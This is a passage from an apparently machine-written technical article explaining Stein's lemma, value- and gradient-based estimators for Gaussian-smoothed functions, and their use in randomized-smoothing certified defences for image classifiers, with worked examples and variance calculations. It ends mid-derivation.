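# Gradient estimation for Gaussian-smoothed losses with Stein's lemma, and its use in randomized-smoothing defences

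## Gaussian-smoothed losses and randomized smoothing

Gaussian smoothing replaces the value of a function f at a point x with the mean of f over points drawn from a normal distribution centred at x. This mean is smooth even where f has corners or jumps, so it can be differentiated where f cannot. Stein's lemma, which machine-learning papers usually credit to a 1981 paper by the statistician Charles Stein, expresses the derivatives as averages too, with a weight on each value of f that depends on the noise. Randomized smoothing, a method for defending image classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs, uses both Gaussian smoothing and Stein's lemma.

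### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes a list x of d pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. F_k(x) denotes the probability of class k, and θ denotes the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Most experiments in this field use either CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and tiny images (d = 3,072), or ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and images of about 150,000 pixel values. A soft classifier outputs all the class probabilities, and a hard classifier outputs only the most probable class.

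Training means adjusting θ to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss −log F_y(x), where y is the true class. The loss is 0.105 if the network gives the true class probability 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives it probability 0.01.

Even when a network has a low loss on ordinary photographs, an attacker can usually make it misclassify an image it had classified correctly, using a change too small for the eye to notice. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a change of length 1 could move one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand of them by 8 levels each. The paper also recounts how stronger attacks broke most of the early defences, which relied on experiments alone. Researchers therefore want a certificate, which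 is a proof that no change below a stated length alters the network's answer.

### Smoothed functions and smoothed classifiers

Let δ be a random vector whose d entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, in short δ ~ N(0, σ²I). The Gaussian-smoothed version of f is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)],

where E denotes the average over δ. Mathematicians know this operation as the Weierstrass transform, the name under which it appears in *Lecture 14* (2019), a set of course notes on certified defences.

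For a one-dimensional example, let f be the step function, 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its smoothed version is Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Smoothing turns the jump into an S-shaped ramp a few σ wide.

Randomized smoothing applies the same smoothing to a classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the ordinary network, called the base classifier, most often returns at x + δ. For each class k, the probability p_k(x) that the base classifier returns k under the noise is a Gaussian-smoothed function. Its underlying f equals 1 where the base classifier returns k and 0 elsewhere, so it is flat except where it jumps. A soft version, G_k(x) = E[F_k(x + δ)], averages the network's probability F_k for each class instead of counting how often that class ranks first. The hard and soft versions can return different classes.

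### The certified radius

Call the most likely class under noise A, with probability p_A, and the runner-up B, with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the hard smoothed classifier returns A at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, maps a probability p to the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. This is much smaller than the typical length of the noise, σ√d, which is about 194 for an ImageNet picture.

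The theorem holds for any network, whatever its size or design, and a later section derives it from Stein's lemma. Cohen and colleagues also showed that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger perturbation, some base classifier with the same two probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its answer. For a particular network, the true safe distance may still be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere, but the formula gives a radius as close to zero as one likes. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base network on its own is as fragile as before.

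### Estimating the probabilities

For a neural network there is no formula for p_A or p_B, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x to guess the top class. They then run it on 100,000 fresh copies, count how often it predicts that class, and convert the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard interval for proportions. The bound is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class with radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound), and otherwise it abstains. This shorter formula comes from setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. Doing so loses little, because in their experience most of the remaining probability went to a single runner-up.

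With 90,000 agreeing copies out of 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius in the example above drops from 0.64 to 0.63. Sampling error reduces the radius far more when p_A is close to 1. Even if all m copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/m), which limits the radius to about 3.8σ for m = 100,000 and 1.5σ for m = 100. Using many copies is slow, and certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

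In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still start from the same radius and confidence bound, and put the usual number of network evaluations at 10,000 to 100,000 per input.

The standard score for a smoothed classifier is its certified accuracy at radius r: the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. These are Cohen and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10% at radius 0:

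| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers standard accuracy. The upper rows drop abruptly to zero because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. For σ = 0.25, that limit is about 0.95, however good the network. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%.

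### Training on noisy inputs

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it certifies very few inputs if the classifier was trained without noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that a standard ImageNet network of this kind reached a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5, compared with 52% for a network trained with noise (Cohen and colleagues reported the 49% above). On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the figures were 7% and 59%.

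A Gaussian in thousands of dimensions puts almost no probability near its centre, so nearly every noisy copy lies at a distance of about σ√d from the clean image. Clean and noisy images are therefore practically separate populations, and training a network on clean ones does not ensure that it classifies noisy ones correctly. Its top-class probability p_A is low, which makes the certified radius small. According to *Lecture 14*, even adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed by an attack, does not fix this if the attack is on the base network without noise.

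Cohen and colleagues' remedy, taken from Lecuyer and colleagues, is to add Gaussian noise to every training image. They used the same σ for training and certification. Training with a different σ gave lower certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a second network that removes noise, in front of it. Salman, Sun and colleagues raised the 4% to 33% this way. Later work used stronger denoisers, but Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoiser's errors push images away from the data the classifier was trained on. They went back to training the classifier to handle this shift. Some training for the noise, or for the errors left by the denoiser, therefore seems hard to avoid.

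### Three objectives that look alike

What should noise training minimize? Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- the average loss under noise, E[−log F_y(x + δ)];
- the loss of the averaged probabilities, −log E[F_y(x + δ)];
- the hard vote, p_y(x), the probability that the base classifier returns the true class at x + δ (here larger is better).

All three contain a Gaussian-smoothed function f, but f is the loss in one, the probability of the true class in another, and the 0-or-1 indicator of a correct answer in the third. Training on noisy images minimizes the average loss, while the certificate depends on the hard vote.

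An invented two-class example shows how much they can differ. Network 1 assigns the true class a probability of 0.6 on 90% of noisy copies and 0.0001 on the rest. Network 2 assigns it a probability of 0.99 on 60% of copies and 0.4 on the rest.

| | Average loss | Loss of averaged probabilities | Hard vote | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Network 2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

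Network 2 does far better on both losses, but its certified radius is a fifth of Network 1's. A network that classifies nearly every noisy copy correctly, but by a small margin, has a large certified radius and a mediocre loss.

Cohen and colleagues give a justification for training on the average loss. They start from the logarithm of the hard vote and replace the discontinuous indicator with the network's smooth probability, which turns the objective into the loss of the averaged probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is an upper bound on this loss, so lowering the average loss lowers the bound. The inequality is exact, but replacing the indicator is only an approximation, and the invented example depends on the error it introduces.

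The distinction also matters to an attacker. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, argue that an attacker who maximizes the average loss is searching for an input that defeats the base network despite the noise, whereas one who maximizes the loss of the averaged probabilities is attacking the smoothed classifier itself. The difference was large in practice (see the section on adversarial training).

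### Two gradients and one difficulty

The gradient of a loss with respect to the input, ∇_x, gives the change in the loss per unit change in each pixel value. An attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the image along this gradient to find a perturbation that raises the loss. Training instead holds the image fixed and lowers the loss by moving the weights against ∇_θ, the gradient with respect to the weights. Adversarial training of a smoothed classifier needs both gradients. For each image, Salman, Yang and colleagues first use ∇_x to find a nearby point where the smoothed classifier does badly, then add noise to that point and use ∇_θ to update the network.

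Stein's lemma gives derivatives with respect to the variable the noise is added to. Noise on the pixels therefore gives ∇_x, while getting the weight gradient ∇_θ from the lemma requires noise on the weights. *Lecture 14* is imprecise on this point, since the lemma appears in the middle of a passage about training the weights.

Both cases require differentiating an integral over thousands of dimensions. Sampling estimates the integral's value well, because the error of an average over m samples shrinks like 1/√m in any dimension. Its derivatives are harder to estimate. For the step function with σ = 0.5, the slope is zero at every sampled point, so the average of the sampled slopes is zero for any m, even though the smoothed function Φ(x/σ) has slope 0.80 at x = 0. Averaging sampled gradients fails in the same way for the hard vote, in every dimension. The loss of the averaged probabilities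 has a different problem. Its gradient is a ratio of two averages, and a ratio of sampled averages is generally biased even when each average is unbiased.

The number of noise samples is also limited. Certification can use 100,000 per image, but Salman, Yang and colleagues could use only one to eight per image at each attack step during training. The problem is how to use a few noisy evaluations to differentiate an average that nobody can compute exactly, and whether those evaluations should be of the function or its gradient.

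## The first and second derivative identities

In the average f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)], the variable x sits inside f, so differentiating the average seems to require differentiating f. A change of variables avoids this. Let q_σ(u) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖u‖²/(2σ²)) be the density of the noise, and let t = x + δ be the noisy input. Then

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(t) q_σ(t − x) dt.

The integral runs over all inputs t, and x now appears only as the centre of the Gaussian density. Moving x shifts the density but leaves the values of f unchanged. The average's rate of change therefore depends on the slope of the density, which exists everywhere, even where f is not differentiable.

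### Differentiating the density

By the chain rule,

∇_x q_σ(t − x) = ((t − x)/σ²) q_σ(t − x).

Taking the gradient under the integral sign, and writing δ for t − x again, gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[δ f(x + δ)] / σ².

We call this the value form of the first derivative because the right-hand side contains values of f but no derivatives of it. The weight on each value is the noise vector divided by σ². In one dimension, the weight is positive to the right of x and negative to the left, so the sum is positive when f tends to be higher on the right.

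We can check the value form with f(x) = x², whose smoothed version, x² + σ², has slope 2x. Expanding the expectation gives E[δ(x + δ)²] = x²E[δ] + 2xE[δ²] + E[δ³]. The odd moments of the noise are zero and E[δ²] = σ², so this equals 2xσ². Dividing by σ² gives the same slope, 2x.

Taking the gradient under the integral sign is the only step of the derivation that needs a condition, and it is enough that E|f(x + δ)| is finite at every x. This holds for every bounded function, including class probabilities and the 0-or-1 indicator behind the hard vote. It also holds for the cross-entropy loss of a standard ReLU network (a network built from units that compute max(z, 0)), because that loss grows at most linearly with distance from x. *Lecture 14* states the value form for every measurable function and does not prove that f_σ is differentiable. Taken literally, that statement is too broad, since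 the Gaussian average of exp(t²) is infinite when σ² ≥ 1/2, but *Lecture 14* applies the result only to functions between 0 and 1, where it holds.

The same argument works for the second derivative, the third, and so on. As Zhu (2021) points out in *Hessian Estimation via Stein's Identity in Black-Box Problems*, f_σ therefore has derivatives of every order even if f is discontinuous.

The identity also extends to any noise with a smooth density p that vanishes at infinity, with the weight δ/σ² replaced by −∇p(δ)/p(δ). For Gaussian noise with a general covariance matrix Σ, which allows the noise to be correlated across pixels, this weight is Σ⁻¹δ.

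### Integration by parts

For a neural network, computing ∇f at a noisy input by backpropagation takes a small multiple of the computation needed for f. An alternative way to estimate ∇f_σ(x) is to average these gradients over the noise, but their expectation E[∇f(x + δ)] equals ∇f_σ(x) only for some f.

Take one dimension first. By the product rule,

d/dt [f(t) q_σ(t − x)] = f′(t) q_σ(t − x) − f(t) ((t − x)/σ²) q_σ(t − x).

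Now integrate over the whole line. If f has no jumps, the left side integrates to the difference between the values of f(t) q_σ(t − x) at the two ends of the line, and both are zero because the Gaussian tail overwhelms f. The right side must then be zero too, so

E[f′(x + δ)] = E[δ f(x + δ)] / σ².

Repeating this for each coordinate and multiplying by σ² gives Stein's lemma:

E[δ f(x + δ)] = σ² E[∇f(x + δ)].

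Combined with the value form, it shows that ∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)]. Call this the gradient form.

Sources use the name "Stein's lemma" for different identities, which can cause confusion about what the lemma requires. *Lecture 14* uses it for the value form, which holds even for functions with no derivative anywhere. *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, by Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), uses it for the equation between weighted values and average gradients, which requires a derivative.

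The integration by parts requires that the boundary term vanish and that f be recoverable from its derivative. In a note on integration by parts, Liu gives a simple sufficient condition for the boundary term to vanish. The integral of a gradient over all of space is zero if the function is integrable, has an integrable gradient, and is weakly differentiable, which permits kinks but not jumps. Here, that function is the product f(t) q_σ(t − x). In one dimension, Chen (2021), in *Stein's Method of Normal Approximation*, requires that f be absolutely continuous, meaning that f equals a constant plus the integral of its derivative, and that the average of |f′| under the noise be finite.

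The step function fails this test. Its slope is 0 at every point except the jump, and integrating 0 does not recover a rise of 1. Suppose more generally that f jumps by an amount J at the point a and is well behaved elsewhere. The product f(t) q_σ(t − x) then jumps by J q_σ(a − x) at t = a, and the integral of the derivative misses exactly this amount. Restoring it gives

f_σ′(x) = E[f′(x + δ)] + J q_σ(a − x).

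The average of ordinary slopes leaves out the jump size J times the noise density at the jump location a. The step function has J = 1 and a = 0, and its ordinary slopes are all zero, so the true slope of f_σ is φ(x/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Differentiating Φ(x/σ) directly gives the same answer. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, the slope is 0.80, as in the earlier example.

The value form gives the same 0.80 without any correction. At x = 0, f = 1 only when the noise is positive, so E[δ f(δ)] is the average of δ with negative values counted as zero. This average is σφ(0) ≈ 0.199, and dividing it by σ² = 0.25 gives 0.80.

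Papers sometimes state the lemma's condition too loosely. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi require f to be "almost differentiable", Stein's term for a function whose change along a line segment is the integral of its gradient along that segment, for almost every starting point. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how pairs of inputs interact in a ReLU network, instead states the lemma for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. This condition is too weak, because the step function satisfies it but the lemma fails for that function. Requiring continuity as well would not be enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 with slope 0 at almost every point. The paper's own results still hold because they concern Lipschitz functions, which include ReLU networks. The value of a Lipschitz function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the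 distance moved, and its change along any line segment is the integral of its slope, so the lemma applies.

### Where the lemma came from

Charles Stein was working on a different problem. According to Chen, who was his doctoral student at Stanford, the idea grew out of a course on nonparametric statistics that Stein taught in the 1960s. Stein wanted his own proof of the combinatorial central limit theorem, which says that certain sums W over a random permutation become approximately normal. He looked at the characteristic function c(t) = E[exp(itW)] and showed that c′(t) + t c(t) tends to zero. The solution of c′(t) + t c(t) = 0 with c(0) = 1 is exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard normal variable. Later he realized that nothing in the argument depended on the complex exponential. With a general function f in its place, the equation becomes

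E[f′(W) − W f(W)] = 0.

This is Stein's lemma for σ = 1. It holds for every absolutely continuous f whose derivative has a finite mean under standard normal noise if and only if W is standard normal. The left side's distance from zero therefore measures how far W is from normal. *A bound for the error in the normal approximation* (Stein, 1972) builds on this to study sums of dependent random variables.

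Nine years later, in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, Stein (1981) obtained an unbiased estimate of the expected squared error of an arbitrary estimate of normal means. The difficulty is that the error depends on the unknown mean. Suppose X is the mean μ plus noise, and the estimate of μ is X + g(X). The squared error expands to

‖X − μ‖² + 2(X − μ)·g(X) + ‖g(X)‖².

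The average of ‖X − μ‖² is dσ², and ‖g(X)‖² can be computed from X. The middle term contains μ, but Stein's lemma replaces its average with 2σ² times the average of Σᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂xᵢ, a sum that can be computed from X alone. Stein used the lemma to replace noise he could not observe with a derivative he could compute. The value form uses the lemma in the opposite direction, because in smoothing the noise is known and the derivative is hard to compute.

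The value form is also called the score-function method, the likelihood-ratio method or, in reinforcement learning, REINFORCE. Probabilists call Stein's lemma Gaussian integration by parts. The gradient and Hessian forms are sometimes called Bonnet's theorem and Price's theorem, respectively.

### Three forms of the second derivative

The Hessian ∇²f_σ(x) is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as x moves. The same change of variables yields it from values of f. Differentiating ((t − x)/σ²) q_σ(t − x) once more produces two terms by the product rule: −I/σ² from the factor in front, and (t − x)(t − x)ᵀ/σ⁴ from the density. Therefore

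∇²f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)(δδᵀ − σ²I)] / σ⁴,

where δδᵀ is the matrix with entries δᵢδⱼ. In one dimension the weight is (δ² − σ²)/σ⁴, which is negative for noise shorter than σ and positive for longer noise. The value form of the second derivative thus compares values of f far from x with values near it, and gives a positive answer when the far ones are higher. Off the diagonal, entry (i, j) is positive when f tends to be higher with pixels i and j moved in the same direction than with them moved in opposite directions.

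Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, reach this formula without mentioning Stein's lemma in the derivation. They treat the noise distribution as a policy, the rule by which an agent in reinforcement learning picks an action, with f as the reward. Writing π for the density of the noisy input and differentiating with respect to its centre, they obtain the weight

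(∇ ln π)(∇ ln π)ᵀ + ∇² ln π.

The general weight applies to any density that is a smooth function of its centre. For Gaussian noise, ∇ ln π = δ/σ² and ∇² ln π = −I/σ², and substituting these into the general weight gives the value form.

The subtracted σ²I is easy to mishandle. Because E[δδᵀ] = σ²I, the whole weight averages to zero, so adding a constant to f changes nothing. Some estimators drop the σ²I and subtract a constant b from f instead. The same fact shows what they compute:

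E[(f(x + δ) − b) δδᵀ] / σ⁴ = ∇²f_σ(x) + ((f_σ(x) − b)/σ²) I.

Qiu and colleagues prove that b = f_σ(x) is the only choice of b that gives the correct Hessian. They also discuss a classical central-difference formula that uses b = f(x). For f(x) = x², the gap f_σ(x) − f(x) is σ², so the formula gives a second derivative of 3 instead of 2, however small σ is.

If gradients are available, a second formula is open. For f without jumps, each component of ∇f_σ is the Gaussian-smoothed version of the corresponding component of ∇f. Applying the value form of the first derivative to those components gives the gradient form of the second derivative:

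∇²f_σ(x) = E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ] / σ².

The second-derivative identity, which averages δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ over the noise δ, contains no second derivative of f, so ∇f may have jump discontinuities. The average is a symmetric matrix, but a single sample generally is not, so Torop and colleagues average each sampled estimate with its transpose.

Integrating by parts again gives the Hessian form, ∇²f_σ(x) = E[∇²f(x + δ)]. This form requires that neither f nor ∇f has jumps. The condition on ∇f is needed for the same reason that the gradient form, E[∇f(x + δ)], requires f to have no jumps.

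### Jumps and kinks

A single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(x, 0), separates these conditions. It is continuous, with a kink at 0 where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Its smoothed version and the first two derivatives are

f_σ(x) = xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ), f_σ′(x) = Φ(x/σ), f_σ″(x) = φ(x/σ)/σ.

The ordinary slope of the unit is the step function, and averaging it gives the correct smoothed slope, Φ(x/σ). Putting the step function into the gradient form of the second derivative gives φ(x/σ)/σ, as in the earlier calculation for the step, and this is also correct. The ordinary second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so the Hessian form incorrectly gives 0.

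The following values are for x = 0.5 and σ = 0.5:

| | Exact | From values | From gradients | From Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function, slope | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | – |
| Step function, second derivative | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| max(x, 0), slope | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | – |
| max(x, 0), second derivative | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

Only the value forms work for a function with jumps, such as the hard vote, which jumps at the decision boundary. Kinks rule out only the Hessian form. The class probabilities and cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network have kinks but no jumps, so averaging their gradients gives the correct smoothed gradient, and averaging their gradients weighted by the noise gives the correct smoothed Hessian.

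Torop and colleagues point out that a ReLU network's logits are linear functions of the input between kinks, so their Hessians are zero almost everywhere and averaging any number of Hessians gives zero. An earlier result had equated the gradient form with the average Hessian, but only for functions whose gradient is continuous, which excludes ReLU networks. Torop and colleagues proved that the gradient form equals the Hessian of the smoothed function for every Lipschitz f.

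The Hessian form can also return a plausible but wrong number, which is harder to notice than an answer of exactly zero. This happens with the loss of a ReLU network, which curves between its kinks because the cross-entropy is a curved function of the network's output. One example is a one-unit network whose output max(x, 0) feeds the two-class cross-entropy loss, f(x) = log(1 + exp(−max(x, 0))). This loss is flat for negative x, and its slope drops from 0 to −0.5 at x = 0. At that point, with σ = 0.5, the Hessian form averages the ordinary second derivative and gives about 0.12. It omits the kink's contribution, which is the change in slope times the noise density there, −0.5 × 0.80 ≈ −0.40. The true second derivative of the smoothed loss is therefore about −0.28, so the Hessian form has the wrong sign.

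In practice, a steep slope can cause much the same problem as a jump, even though the identities distinguish the two. If the step is replaced by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001 around zero, there is no jump, so the average slope is exactly right, about 0.80 for σ = 0.5 at x = 0. But only about one noisy input in 1,250 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000, and all the others contribute zero. A confident classifier can behave like this near its decision boundary, and an average over a few sampled gradients will then usually miss the slope even though the identity holds.

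### Noise level and curvature

The density depends on σ as well as on x, so the same method shows how the smoothed function changes when the noise grows. Differentiating q_σ(u) with respect to σ multiplies it by (‖u‖² − dσ²)/σ³. Hence

∂f_σ(x)/∂σ = E[f(x + δ)(‖δ‖² − dσ²)] / σ³.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of δδᵀ is ‖δ‖² and the trace of σ²I is dσ², so taking the trace of the value form of the second derivative gives the same average divided by σ⁴ instead of σ³. It follows that

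∂f_σ/∂σ = σ · trace(∇²f_σ).

This is the heat equation. If f is the initial temperature at each point of a body, f_σ is the temperature after heat has spread for a time proportional to σ². Points colder than their surroundings, where the trace is positive, warm up, and hotter points cool down. The derivation used only values of f, so the equation also holds for functions with jumps. Both sides equal 2σ for f(x) = x² and −xφ(x/σ)/σ² for the step function.

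For the hard vote, the heat equation describes how the class probabilities at an image x change as the noise increases. If x is at a peak of p_A, the probability of its most likely class, the trace of the Hessian of p_A is zero or negative, so a little more noise cannot raise p_A to first order. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) need not shrink, because it also has σ as a factor. For example, if the only decision boundary is flat and at distance d from x, p_A = Φ(d/σ) falls as σ rises, but the radius stays equal to d.

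Integrating the heat equation from 0 to σ gives the gap between the smoothed function and the original at any point where f is continuous:

f_σ(x) − f(x) = ∫₀^σ s · trace(∇²f_s(x)) ds.

If f is smooth and σ is small, the trace barely changes over the range of integration and the gap is about (σ²/2) trace(∇²f(x)). Methods that replace input noise with a curvature penalty start from this approximation. It is unreliable for the ReLU unit, whose ordinary second derivative is zero away from the kink, so the predicted gap there is zero. At x = 0.5, this prediction is almost exactly right for σ = 0.1, where the gap is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but for σ = 0.5 the noise often reaches the kink and the gap is 0.042.

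In high dimensions the gap can be large even for a smooth function. Balasubramanian and Ghadimi quote a bound due to Yurii Nesterov: if the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, then |f_σ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ²Ld/2. The bound follows from the heat equation, because each of the d diagonal entries of ∇²f_s is at most L in size, so the integrand is at most sLd. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the bound is 96L. This is a worst case and does not cover functions with kinks, but it is too large to guarantee that f_σ stays close to f at the noise levels used for certification. The gradients can differ too. The identities give the exact gradient of f_σ, which can point in quite a different direction from the gradient of f at the clean image.

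## Unbiased estimators and their variance

The derivative identities contain averages over all possible noise vectors, and a computer can only average over some of them. Let δ₁, …, δₘ be m independent draws from N(0, σ²I). Replacing the expectation in the value form with a mean over these draws gives the value-based estimator of the smoothed gradient,

ĝ_val = (1/m) Σᵢ δᵢ f(x + δᵢ) / σ²,

and the gradient form gives the backpropagated estimator,

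ĝ_back = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇f(x + δᵢ).

The value-based estimator needs only evaluations of f, while the backpropagated estimator also needs a backward pass through the network for each draw. For a smooth function, both have the same expected value, but their variances can differ greatly.

### Smoothed and unsmoothed targets

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value equals the quantity it estimates. The expectation of a mean is the mean of the expectations, so ĝ_val has expectation E[δ f(x + δ)]/σ², which equals ∇f_σ(x) by the value form. This holds for any number of draws. By the same argument, ĝ_back has expectation E[∇f(x + δ)], which equals ∇f_σ(x) if f has no jumps.

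The expectations also have to exist. *Subdifferentially Polynomially Bounded Functions and Gaussian Smoothing-Based Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Lei, Pong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the value form holds for every continuous function whose slope grows at most polynomially with distance from the origin. This class includes neural networks with the common activation functions. Polynomial growth also guarantees a finite variance, which unbiasedness alone does not. For instance, exp(x²/(3σ²)) has a finite Gaussian average, but its value-based estimator has infinite variance.

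Both estimators are biased for the gradient of the original function. If f(x) = x³, then f_σ(x) = x³ + 3σ²x, and both estimators average to 3x² + 3σ² instead of 3x². Using a smaller σ reduces this bias, but taking more draws does not. Zhu shows that for sufficiently smooth functions the bias shrinks in proportion to σ².

Much of the theory of value-based estimators comes from Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, who in 2017 analysed Gaussian smoothing as a way to minimize functions without computing derivatives. *Improving Dimension Dependence in Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2024) compares their bounds with newer ones. If the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, Nesterov and Spokoiny's bound on the length of ∇f_σ(x) − ∇f(x) is (σ/2)L(d + 3)^(3/2). Wang and colleagues prove a bound of Lσ√d. This bound follows almost immediately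 from the gradient form, because the difference is the average of ∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖, and the average length of δ is at most σ√d. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the older bound is about 21,000L and the newer one 14L.

The bias of ∇f_σ relative to ∇f matters in optimization, where the goal is to minimize f and the user can make σ as small as the noise allows. In randomized smoothing, the defender protects the smoothed classifier, so ∇f_σ is the correct target and its distance from ∇f is not an error. But σ also sets the scale of the certified radius, so the defender cannot choose it to suit the estimator.

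### The variance for a linear function

Suppose that near x the function is linear, f(x + δ) = c + a·δ, so that its value at x is c and its gradient is a. Smoothing changes neither. A single draw of the value-based estimator is δ(c + a·δ)/σ², and its squared length is

‖δ‖² (c² + 2c(a·δ) + (a·δ)²) / σ⁴.

The average of ‖δ‖² is dσ², so the c² term contributes c²d/σ². The middle term is odd in δ and averages to zero. For the last term, rotate the axes so that a points along the first one. Then E[‖δ‖²δ₁²] is E[δ₁⁴] = 3σ⁴ from the first coordinate plus σ⁴ from each of the other d − 1, or (d + 2)σ⁴ in total. The mean squared length of one draw, its second moment, is therefore

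c²d/σ² + (d + 2)‖a‖².

Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖a‖², gives the variance summed over all pixels, c²d/σ² + (d + 1)‖a‖². Averaging m draws divides this variance by m.

For a linear function with gradient *a*, the backpropagated estimator has zero variance because it equals *a* at every noisy input. A single draw therefore gives the exact gradient.

The c² term does not depend on the gradient. It comes from cδ/σ², which has mean zero but adds noise to every draw. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) with σ = 0.25, a true-class probability of c = 0.9, and m = 128 draws, the c² term alone produces a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(c²d/(mσ²)) ≈ 17.6. If a function takes values between 0 and 1 and its smoothed value is 0.9, its smoothed gradient has length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9))/σ ≈ 0.70, by a bound derived in the section on certificates. The error is therefore at least 25 times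 as long as the gradient, and the estimate typically points about 88 degrees away from it. This explains why an attack that Salman, Yang and colleagues built on the value-based estimator failed (see the section on adversarial training).

### Baselines and antithetic pairs

Since E[δ] = 0, subtracting a constant b from every value of f leaves the expectation of ĝ_val unchanged. Such a constant is called a baseline. With b = f(x), each draw becomes

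δ(f(x + δ) − f(x)) / σ²,

and for the linear function this is δ(a·δ)/σ². The c² term has gone and the variance is (d + 1)‖a‖² per draw. An antithetic pair achieves the same by evaluating f on both sides of x:

δ(f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)) / (2σ²).

In the CIFAR-10 example, either method reduces the typical error from about 18 times the length of the gradient to √(3,073/128) ≈ 4.9 times, which is an error of 3.4 if the gradient has its maximum length of 0.70. The estimate now points about 78 degrees away from the gradient, which is usable over many steps but poor for a single step. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes 3,073 draws, and reducing it to a tenth of that length takes about 307,000, three times as many evaluations as Cohen and colleagues used to certify an image.

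For a linear function, finite differences work much better. Evaluating f at x and at one small step from x along each pixel gives the exact gradient after 3,073 evaluations, while the random estimate after the same number still has an error as large as the gradient. Lei and colleagues note that the advantage of Gaussian smoothing over such finite differences is still debated. The random estimator is useful when only a few evaluations are possible. It is also useful when f has jumps, because small finite differences approximate the derivative of f rather than that of f_σ.

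Antithetic pairs need two evaluations per draw, while the baseline needs one, plus a single evaluation of f(x) shared by all draws. With 128 evaluations, the error is 6.9 times the gradient's length for pairs and 4.9 times for the baseline. Pairs are better when f curves, because they cancel every even term in f, including the quadratic one. *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (Ji, Li and Song, 2026) derives the covariance matrix of one pair for a quadratic function, ‖∇f‖²I + ∇f∇fᵀ. Its trace is (d + 1)‖∇f‖², the same variance as for a linear function.

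For a general f, an approximation shows which baseline is best. In high dimensions ‖δ‖² is nearly always close to dσ², so the second moment of one draw is approximately

(d/σ²) E[(f(x + δ) − b)²].

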